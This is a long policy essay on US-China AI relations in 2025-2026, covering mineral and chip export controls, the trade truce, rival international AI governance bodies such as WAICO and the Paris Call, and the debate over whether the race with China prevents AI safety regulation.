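Chinese controls affect industries well beyond AI. Manufacturers use gallium in radar and power electronics, germanium in fibre-optic cables and infrared lenses, and antimony in ammunition and flame retardants. Small amounts of the rare earths dysprosium and terbium keep magnets working at high temperatures in car motors, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), and a new refinery takes years to build.

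China's ban of December 2024 was a direct reply to American chip controls. Washington announced new controls on 2 December, and China "quickly responded", according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). In October 2025, China also copied an American method. It claimed control over foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths, just as Washington controls foreign chips that depend on American technology.

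Press reports often speak of one suspension of the mineral controls, but there are two, with different end dates, and some controls never stopped:

| Chinese control | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024, first clause | Any civilian-military item for American military users or uses | In force |
| December 2024, second clause | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, with stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
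| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force, with licences case by case |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, foreign products made with Chinese ones, and some battery and processing technology | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The April 2025 licences may be Beijing's most useful tool. Because officials handle applications one at a time, they can slow them down without announcing anything, and the other side can't easily tell whether a delay is political or just a backlog. American officials have complained that rare-earth magnets are arriving too slowly, Stan reported, citing Bloomberg.

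### An unwritten bargain

The truce followed a quick exchange of trade restrictions in the autumn of 2025. On 30 September, the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed companies. This "affiliates rule" would have covered thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. In October, China announced its broadest rare-earth controls. Trade negotiators worked out terms in Kuala Lumpur, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, and both governments suspended their newest measures. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for one year from 10 November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

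Part of the arrangement was never written down. Stan describes it as an understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology controls while China kept critical minerals flowing. Without published terms, neither side can prove that the other has broken them, but each has accused the other of doing so. American officials point to slow magnet deliveries. The Chinese foreign ministry said on 17 November 2026 that the new chip rule ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

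The AI dialogue has developed within the trade truce. In September 2026, Bessent discussed the dialogue with the Chinese in the same round of contacts that extended the truce by two months (ChinaTechNews.com, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). The two sides were now renewing the truce for two months at a time instead of a year, and it covered much more than chips and minerals. On the Chinese side alone, it included tariffs, port fees and restrictions on 27 American organisations (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, 2026).

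### A chip rule three days before a summit

Washington announced the rule on renting compute on 16 November, as Trump was leaving for Asia. It took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. Chinese officials could well have seen the timing as deliberate pressure, and Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) observed that Trump often makes threats about technology before such meetings.

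The Commerce Department's rule also has a domestic explanation. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and Nvidia partner, had reportedly bought $12 billion worth of Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The department was heavily criticized for allowing this. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Before the announcement, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

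The domestic explanation fits the week's events better than a plan to pressure Xi, because officials had been promising a replacement rule since May 2025. The rule was still deliberate, though. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Commerce Department stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and ordered its release. The Treasury also leads the AI talks with China, so Chinese negotiators could hardly treat the new restriction on China's AI companies as the work of another part of the government.

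Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures should Washington "insist on going its own way". Beijing could have retaliated by letting its suspension of the gallium ban expire on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November, it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Chinese trade researcher Zhou Mi called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility".

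Goodwill is one possible reason. Another is that the ban is more useful as a threat, since using it would push American buyers to look harder for other suppliers. The two-month term keeps the threat close. A new chip control did not end the truce, and Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI on the day the control took effect. According to Reuters, Bessent said afterwards that this understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

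### "Chips for safety"

If China wants chips and the United States wants Chinese developers to be careful, Washington could ease its export controls in return for Chinese commitments to stronger safety measures. The Chinese delegation had something like this in mind at the Geneva talks in 2024.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the United States should refuse, as it did then. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) also rejects a grand bargain to end the competition over AI as neither realistic nor desirable. His main reason is that China has changed. The Shanghai AI Laboratory now runs its own tests for extreme risks, with results that a co-founder of Anthropic found similar to his company's. If Chinese institutions already worry about these risks, Washington does not need to offer them anything in return for doing so, and the two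 sides can compare testing methods because both would benefit.

Trading chips for safety commitments also gives a government a motive to hold back precautions it would have taken anyway, so that it can trade them later. Another risk is that a government can drop a commitment more easily than its counterpart can recover chips it has delivered. If the United States delivered 100,000 chips every three months and China dropped its commitments after a year, China would keep 400,000 chips, and the United States might not discover the breach for some time.

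Renting would solve part of that problem. If Chinese companies used the same 400,000 chips in American data centres, Washington could cut off their access on the day it discovered a breach. Few people in either capital would like this arrangement, because Chinese companies would be training their best models on machines within reach of American intelligence agencies, and American politicians would have to explain why they were helping those companies. But the November rule leaves renting in the United States open, so there is a basis for such a deal.

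Chinese officials could fairly object that Singer's alternative asks China to cooperate while the controls stay unchanged. They might add that testing also takes compute, and that a laboratory short of chips will probably put training and serving customers first. The objection is weaker because China is not buying all the chips it is allowed to.

### The chips China did not buy

By September 2026, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each. Hardly any had been delivered because Chinese customs was blocking them, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders because it was trying to build up its own chip industry.

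Chinese AI companies clearly wanted American chips. Reuters reported that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had gone to data centres used by these companies while the Commerce Department delayed its new rule, and that the department had reportedly chosen to ignore smuggling. But the Chinese government turned the H200 away, presumably to protect Chinese chipmakers' sales and to avoid relying on a supplier that Washington could cut off again.

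This also weakens the "chips for safety" idea from the Chinese side. An offer of more H200s would be worth little to a government that is stopping them at customs. Beijing might still accept better chips or, more likely, the machines to make its own, but Washington is least willing to sell those. Bessent said that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy and that Trump had taken a "very firm line" on this.

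### How controls might help

One argument for the controls is that they preserve an American lead, which leaves time for safety. A developer seven months ahead can spend three months on testing and still finish first. The controls have probably contributed to the lead, since a shortage of chips is one reason leading Chinese training runs are so much smaller than American ones. But their contribution is hard to separate from that of money, and the rented chips show how much the controls let through. According to Stan, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours a larger American lead, had forecast that the foreign sources covered by the November rule would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute.

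Even a secure lead helps with safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it. But Bessent said that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that sees its lead as a defence has little reason to let it shrink to allow more testing. In game theorists' models of the race, a wider gap between very hostile rivals can also make the one behind more reckless.

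The second possible benefit is leverage. The evidence for it from 2025 is fairly good, though most of it comes from China's side. Within about a month of announcing its October rare-earth rules, Beijing got the United States to suspend its affiliates rule, so this kind of pressure can change a rival's policy. But each side used its leverage to get the other's trade measures eased, and neither is known to have obtained a safety commitment. According to Stan, the US trade representative said that chip controls did not come up at the May 2026 summit. A government that refuses to discuss lifting a control gives its rival little reason to make concessions.

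Some advocates of controls also want to keep chips traceable, because any future limit on AI development would require knowing where large amounts of compute are. Licensed sales leave a record of the buyer, the number of chips and the remote users, and the November rule requires data centres to find out who ultimately owns their customers. Inspectors could one day use these records, or features built into the chips.

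So far, little compute has moved through the channel with the best records, because of Chinese customs controls, while a great deal has moved through channels with poor records. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called remote access the "path of least resistance" for organisations that could not import chips directly. Closing that path could push Chinese companies towards American data centres, where their use would be easy to see, or towards smuggled or Chinese-made chips, which Washington cannot count. Making chips traceable may also give Beijing a reason to keep them out, even if it reassures Washington. In July 2025, after American politicians proposed that exported chips should report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain supposed security risks in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia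 denied that the chip had any backdoor.

### How controls might do harm

The Chinese foreign ministry describes US chip export controls as an attempt to suppress China's high-tech industries. It would say so whether or not Chinese leaders believed it, so its statements are weak evidence of what they fear. China's decision to block Nvidia's H200 chips is stronger evidence, because it keeps useful chips from Chinese developers who are short of compute. The government must expect American restrictions to last or get worse.

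American sources make the Chinese reading easy to believe. CNAS wrote that the 2022 controls used restrictions "to maintain as large a lead as possible over China", and the January 2026 rule on the H200, which loosened the controls, cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority". Washington's stated concern is military, and the November rule lists cyber-espionage and weapons of mass destruction among the dangers. The exemption for recommendation systems fits that concern. But the chips that train a model for a hospital can also train one for an army, so a control broad enough to hinder the Chinese military will also hold back Chinese business, and Chinese leaders can feel threatened by American policy even if they understand it correctly.

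If Chinese leaders think the United States wants to keep China permanently behind, they will see an American proposal to slow AI development as another attempt to do so, which would make any agreement on restraint harder to reach.

The controls may also be ending the mutual dependence that gives each side a reason for restraint. The truce exists because each government could seriously damage the other in October 2025. China is now building its own chip supply chain, and the United States is organising friendly countries around alternative supplies through a grouping called Pax Silica. If both succeed, cutting off supplies will do less damage and be a weaker deterrent. Rhodium Group wrote that, with the October 2023 controls, Washington was betting that time was on its side and that diplomacy could contain the retaliation. Neither bet has clearly failed. The bet on diplomacy looked weaker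 in October 2025, when retaliation went further than before, and stronger in November 2026, when Beijing extended its suspensions despite the new rule.

Dependence also has drawbacks, because it made both governments feel vulnerable. If China could make its own chips, it might be less anxious about American intentions and therefore easier to talk to. But it would also have less to gain from American goodwill and more compute that outsiders couldn't count.

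How much the controls have sped up China's chip industry is disputed. In September 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, well beyond the 14-to-16-nanometre level at which the controls were meant to stop China. *Where the Chips Fall* treats the phone as the most dramatic case of Americans underestimating Chinese workarounds. China had already made domestic chip production a national goal in a 2015 industrial plan, and SMIC was producing simple 7-nanometre chips for bitcoin mining before October 2022. The controls therefore did not start the effort, but they probably gave it customers, because Chinese companies that would once have bought from Nvidia had to consider Huawei. The block on the H200 has the same effect.

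A phone processor is also weak evidence that China can make large AI chips in the numbers that frontier laboratories need. Bessent thinks the country's chip industry is "probably many years behind". He has an interest in saying so, but the money Chinese companies spent on renting and smuggling Nvidia chips supports his view. For now, China seems to have suffered much of the harm of separation without having a full replacement.

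Judging roughly by the dates, chip disputes have not stopped the two countries' leaders from agreeing on broad principles. Washington tightened its chip rules in October 2023, and a month later Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. In November 2024 they affirmed human control over nuclear weapons, about two weeks before the next round of controls. The military understanding of November 2026 came three days after the announcement of the rule on renting. More detailed work has fared worse. The Geneva talks had no second round, and the two governments have still not said publicly what their incident channel covers.

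Four cases are too few to be conclusive, and nobody knows what the talks would have produced without the controls. Leaders may also agree on principles easily because principles commit them to little. But the pattern fits the idea that controls do most harm where officials would have to share details or accept limits, since suspicious governments avoid those commitments. The next deadlines are in early 2027. China's two mineral suspensions expire on 10 and 27 January, and foreign data centres that already supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies need American licences by 17 February.

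## Why do China and the United States back different international bodies?

In November 2023, a year after the first American chip controls, the United States and China signed the same declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, where the British government had gathered 28 countries and the European Union. But by the end of 2026, China had founded its own international AI organisation, and the United States had told the UN Security Council that no new global structure should constrain AI.

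### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain invited China to the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park over objections from some British politicians. The governments there agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and left each country free to choose its own rules.

In 2024, China and the United States each drafted a UN General Assembly resolution on civilian AI and co-sponsored the other's. The American resolution, adopted in March, called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and for the protection of human rights throughout a system's life. The Chinese resolution followed in July and, according to *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), connected AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. Both passed by consensus. Sponsoring a non-binding resolution commits a government to little, but a government that found its rival's principles intolerable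 probably would not have co-sponsored them.

The split had already begun at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where China took part but did not sign the ministers' statement. The United States, Britain and their partners also formed their network of AI safety institutes without China. However, one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, was among the 16 companies that made voluntary safety commitments in Seoul.

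| Date | Text or body | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed |
| March 2024 | UN resolution on trustworthy AI | Drafted | Co-sponsored |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | Signed | Did not sign |
| July 2024 | UN resolution on capacity-building | Co-sponsored | Drafted |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Refused | Signed |
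| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Signed | Signed |
| July 2026 | World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Stayed out | Founded |
| November 2026 | Paris Call | Took part, did not sign | Did not sign |

About 60 countries signed the Paris statement of February 2025, which was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable. The United States refused to sign because it wanted less talk of safety. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that America's priority was to win the AI race, and he treated worries about safety as a hindrance. Britain also refused, partly because it wanted more talk of safety. Its government thought the statement was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security.

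A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, signed a declaration. It contained only voluntary measures, which is probably why so many countries signed. American officials had not changed their position, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said there that "we totally reject global governance of AI". His colleague Sriram Krishnan said that Washington wanted the world to use the "American AI stack", from chips to applications.

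### What China has built

Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Two of its principles were respect for each state's sovereignty over AI and the development of AI as a public good under the UN. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, followed it with a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed the organisation that became WAICO.

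Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). They included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that another group, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July. The Chinese financial news outlet Yicai (2026) reported that by November the ministry counted 38 founding members. About 40% of the world's people live in the member countries, more than two-fifths of them in China. The Indian magazine India's World observed that no Western or strongly Western-aligned country was among the founders.

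Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviewed the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with suppliers, training people, aligning technical standards and governance rules, and encouraging open-source development. Its stated purposes include addressing the risks of AI, but none of its listed functions involves testing frontier models or limiting their development.

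Any state may apply to join. A council of all the members decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, provided that two-thirds of the members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes could then carry a decision. China would therefore have no formal veto. Its influence is more likely to come from hosting the headquarters and supplying the technology, and perhaps from money. Members' dues follow the Universal Postal Union's system, in which poorer countries pay less, and the council may also accept contributions from companies.

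The WAICO agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, the Beijing Daily (2026) reported, and the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to do so and that the organisation was still being set up. Magliveras worries that WAICO could start work with three members and wait years for the rest.

According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi called WAICO an answer to the Global South (the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America). Many of those countries want help with AI, and few have much technology of their own. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, leaves open whether members will shape common standards or adopt Chinese ones.

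### What the United States offers instead

The Trump administration mostly offers other countries AI products. In July 2025 the president ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI exports programme. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. The government helps sell the packages it selects, with diplomatic support and access to federal loans and guarantees.

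Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is closer to an alliance. Its members promise to cooperate on supplies of minerals, energy, chips and data centres, and to depend less on suppliers who might cut them off. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the founding declaration with the United States. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, and India joined the next month, during the New Delhi summit. The declaration is non-binding and concerns supply and investment, so, like WAICO's, it is not a safety agreement.

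*World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises an analysis by a Chinese research institute, which contrasts China's open and inclusive path with an American one of export controls and exclusive blocs. This is partly fair, since any state can apply to WAICO, while Pax Silica is for countries that the United States trusts. But the comparison leaves out China's own controls on minerals, and both governments are using their groupings to win customers.

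Some American analysts are open about the commercial stakes. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that the spread of Chinese regulatory standards would make it easier for Chinese companies to export models and more expensive for American ones to operate abroad. If that is right, the United States hurts its own companies by leaving the bodies where countries write those standards. Trump's AI Action Plan calls for countering Chinese influence in international bodies, but his administration has cut the State Department's staff and budget for cyber diplomacy.

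### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for civilian AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, including scientists from both China and the United States, and assesses the evidence on what AI can do and what harm it may cause. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies and others, and held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can make binding rules, and Magliveras saw no discussion at the UN of a treaty to regulate AI.

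In February 2026, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the panel, which was approved 117 to 2. China supports the panel, and its Action Plan calls the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. This support has required little of Beijing so far, because no UN body has asked to inspect a Chinese laboratory. Basu suspects that China will use WAICO to line up votes before UN meetings. Countries often do this. The G7 and the European Union, for example, agree on positions in advance.

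### The Security Council in September 2026

CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that Council members disagreed in September 2025 about whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to each country. The argument resumed on 23 September 2026, at a session France convened. This time the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both asked governments for safeguards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted countries to agree that AI must not help build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing.

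Kratsios replied for the United States that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". He offered allies and partners a share in the technology's benefits, according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, sided with the companies and said Britain would seek a single set of global safety standards when it chairs the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

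Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, objected for a different reason. He warned that if a few countries set the pace of frontier AI and held others back with restrictions, a safety agenda could become a way to exclude them from the technology. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) quotes him as saying that decisions "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". Dar still wanted humans to limit how fast AI's capabilities grow, but he wanted all countries to have a say in forums under the UN.

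Pakistan is a founding member of WAICO and a close partner of China, so Dar's speech suited Beijing. But the complaint is also common among countries that aren't close to China, and *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (Dunya News, 2026) reported similar demands a week later. The American chip rule of November 2026 then gave the complaint some support. Three of the five countries the rule singles out for licences, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, are in WAICO. Nothing suggests that membership played a part, but companies in those countries may still doubt that the next restriction will be about safety.

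Dar's warning applies much better to controls on chips than to a cap on the most advanced models. A cap would hold back American and Chinese laboratories first, giving countries behind them time to catch up. Those countries would lose only if the cap also stopped them from using or building weaker models.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 French President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, most of them by video. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries among the signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026) reports that the Canadian government had said the list was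 open to new names, so these three may have signed late.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral are among the companies that signed. No Chinese company signed, and neither did Google or Meta. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion but did not sign.

The signatories promised to develop a common way of evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings. They also said they would work towards a shared classification of serious incidents. Developers promised to build in ways to shut down the models they control, including during training. The declaration sets no shared limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked force.

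Much of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is close to what Chinese negotiators wanted from their own talks with the United States that month, yet China did not sign it. The text lists earlier efforts that the signatories are building on, including two G7 initiatives and the Security Council session, but omits WAICO and China's other initiatives. A Chinese diplomat could agree with most of the text and still see the signatories as a group built around other countries' initiatives.

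Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

### How much of the split is about values?

Basu gives the main reasons to think the disagreement is ideological. In his view, the Chinese government sees AI governance as a way to strengthen state control rather than protect individual freedom, and wants international rules to reflect that. A country that adopts a Chinese model may also get Chinese censorship, because the model might block content about the right to protest wherever people use it. On this view, common rules would either have no substance or legitimize Chinese practices.

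The two governments' stated principles differ less neatly than this suggests:

| Subject | China | United States under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Public AI services must uphold "core socialist values" | Opposes foreign content rules, but tells federal agencies to buy models without what it calls ideological bias |
| Sovereignty | Each state governs its own AI, with the UN as the main forum between them | Each state governs its own AI, with no global authority |
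| Rights | Recognises them, but gives more weight to development and public order | Stresses free speech, but has left the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes digital rights |
| Development | Wider access through WAICO and the UN | Wider access through American exports |
| Open-weight models | In favour | In favour |

The American rule on AI content covers what the government buys, which makes it much weaker than the Chinese rule on what any public chatbot may tell anyone. A treaty against "harmful" AI output would soon run into disagreement, since Beijing would count political dissent as harmful and Washington would not. Open weights reduce the problem a little because others can retrain a model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. But few ministries in poor countries have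 the engineers to do the same.

Neither China nor the United States wants an outside authority over its own laboratories. Both governments also support open-weight models, mainly out of self-interest. Chinese companies gain foreign users by publishing their models, and the Trump administration wants American models to win those users back. This shared support makes a common limit on publishing dangerous models less likely.

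Most of the dangers of frontier AI have little to do with free speech. Communist and liberal officials would both object to an engineered epidemic or a model that nobody can shut down. Siddiqui and colleagues also found that Chinese and American documents overlap more on dangerous capabilities than on privacy. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union were further apart ideologically than the United States and China are now, yet in 1968 the two superpowers agreed on a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They also shared an interest in keeping the bomb from other countries, which fits Dar's suspicion of agreements among the powerful.

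Values can still influence technical work. Chinese testers have treated chemical hazards as a matter of content security, so China and the United States would have some disagreement to resolve about the purpose of even a shared test for weapons knowledge, though that seems solvable.

The arrival of a new American administration between the Bletchley and Paris summits better explains the changes since 2023 than political systems or rivalry alone. Trump's officials distrust regulation at home and international bodies in general, and they have opposed AI rules from allies as well as from China. China was a one-party state and the United States a democracy at the time of both summits, and the chip controls were already in force when the two governments sponsored each other's resolutions.

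Rivalry better explains why each power has built a grouping that the other is unlikely to join. China gains markets, influence over standards and the status of a founder. The United States gains customers and suppliers that China can't easily cut off. Neither would get these benefits from a forum they ran together, however similar their fears about AI.

### Allies who disagree and countries in both camps

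Shared values alone do not decide who can agree on AI rules. The United States and the European Union share many values, but they have quarrelled about digital rules for most of Trump's second term. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. That December his administration barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, from the United States, accusing him of pressing American platforms to censor speech.

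European governments have often been closer to China than to the United States on procedure. EU members signed the 2025 Paris statement, as China did, and supported the UN panel that the United States opposed. EU and Chinese laws both provide for labels on AI-generated content. Europe's reasons differ from China's, since the EU's AI Act is meant to protect individual rights.

Many other countries have joined bodies on both sides. Kenya is a founding member of both the Western-led network of AI safety institutes and WAICO. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI, which works with the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. India and the United Arab Emirates have so far stayed out of WAICO, but they belong to both Pax Silica and BRICS, a group that includes China and Russia and has called for the UN to lead on AI.

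Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed the institutions China was proposing, but were open to working with several powers at once. The signatures in Shanghai two months later made the first claim out of date, at least formally, but are consistent with the second. A government short of engineers and data centres has good reason to take both Chinese training and American chips. Some of these countries might also carry messages between the two powers.

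Countries can easily belong to both sides while membership requires so little. WAICO has not started work, and its members have not had to adopt a Chinese standard that would shut out American products. Pax Silica's declaration is not binding. The chip licences are stricter, because a data centre in Indonesia or Brazil that wants American chips may have to turn away large Chinese customers.

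## Does fear of falling behind stop states and companies restraining themselves?

A government can restrain its own AI companies without joining any international body. The usual objection is that a country that regulates alone hands the lead to its rival. Senator Ted Cruz raised this objection when he announced a 2025 hearing on winning the AI race. He said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without burdening developers with European-style rules.

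The objection is that rules slow a country's developers and shrink its lead over a rival that does not adopt the same rules. If the lead disappeared, the country would also lose its say over the technology, because its rules would no longer apply to the best models.

The more a rule slows development, the faster it erodes a country's lead. Suppose American developers lead by seven months and Chinese developers keep up their present pace. A rule that slows American development by 5% uses up 0.6 months of the lead each year, so the lead lasts almost 12 years. A 20% slowdown uses it up in about three. A 30-day test before each release shortens the lead by one month in total, provided that work on the next model continues during the test. These figures probably overstate the loss, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would slow down a little too. The objection that restraint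 means falling behind is therefore much stronger against heavy rules than against light ones.

### Does deregulation buy security?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls the policy of giving up safety rules for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, accepts national security as the aim and asks whether deregulation serves it. It does so only if a temporary gain in speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules cause much delay, and being first adds more security than rushing takes away.

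Like Arbel and Tokson, Abiri doubts that a lead can last, because AI knowledge spreads quickly. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. Researchers often change employers, and developers released about two-thirds of 2023's foundation models as open source. Abiri also cites the shrinking gap in Arena votes, which is weaker evidence. The evidence is persuasive about any single model, but a country can lose its advantage in each model within months and still stay ahead by releasing the next one, as the United States has done since 2023.

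On delay, Abiri points to regulators that work quickly. Britain's financial regulator let firms test products under supervision and authorised them 40% faster than usual. American drug regulators cut their median review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 after a series of reforms. These examples show that a well-run review is quicker than a badly run one, but they don't compare having a review with having none, and 9.9 months is longer than the average American lead in AI. There is now some direct evidence from AI. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing needed for the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. That is much less than a 20% slowdown, but it isn't negligible.

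Abiri thinks dropping safeguards to move faster does more harm than good over any period. In the next few years, countries that did so would face more AI-assisted hacking and disinformation. Later, models could help small groups make biological weapons that once only state laboratories could produce, and eventually developers might deploy systems that nobody can control. If each power drops its protections because the other might, both end up exposed, which Abiri calls "mutually assured deregulation".

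Abiri's argument is most convincing for protections that don't slow AI developers. One example is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which a country can require by itself without falling behind. The argument is less convincing for rules that delay models, since an American rule does not stop a Chinese company from publishing a dangerous model a few months later. Abiri's case that deregulation doesn't make a country more secure is stronger than the case that regulating alone would.

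### The American fight over state laws

In the United States, competition with China became part of the debate over whether Congress should override the states' AI laws (preemption). In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that without it the country would lose the race to China. OpenAI and Google had already made similar complaints about state rules to the White House. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

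Trump tried again on 11 December 2025, with an executive order that pushed for federal standards and told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in Congress published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden only state laws that specifically regulate the development of models, and only for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. ArcaMax reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a safety group, said even this took too much from the states. None of the three main federal bills of December 2026 would override stronger state laws. The proposed ban had gone from ten years to nothing while Chinese models were mostly catching up.

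US states had meanwhile passed their own laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois goes further and will require annual independent audits from 2028. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks. Publishing a document costs a company far less than delaying a model, so these laws show that American legislators will accept light rules despite the race, but not whether they would accept a real slowdown.

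The Trump administration has also changed its position. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. Until then, officials had dismissed concerns about national security risks from AI and focused mainly on trying to override state safety laws. On 2 June Trump signed his order on testing before release, which provides for up to 30 days of early access. Developers can decline to take part, but the order is still a real concession from an administration that had described Biden's safety requirements as a threat to American leadership.

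By December the voluntary approach was becoming less voluntary. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also say that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. It is one of three bills that would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department:

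| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Schiff | Trahan |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Power over releases | Government can block a dangerous model | Government must approve advanced models | Government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards |
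| Power to limit the pace of development | Yes | No | No |

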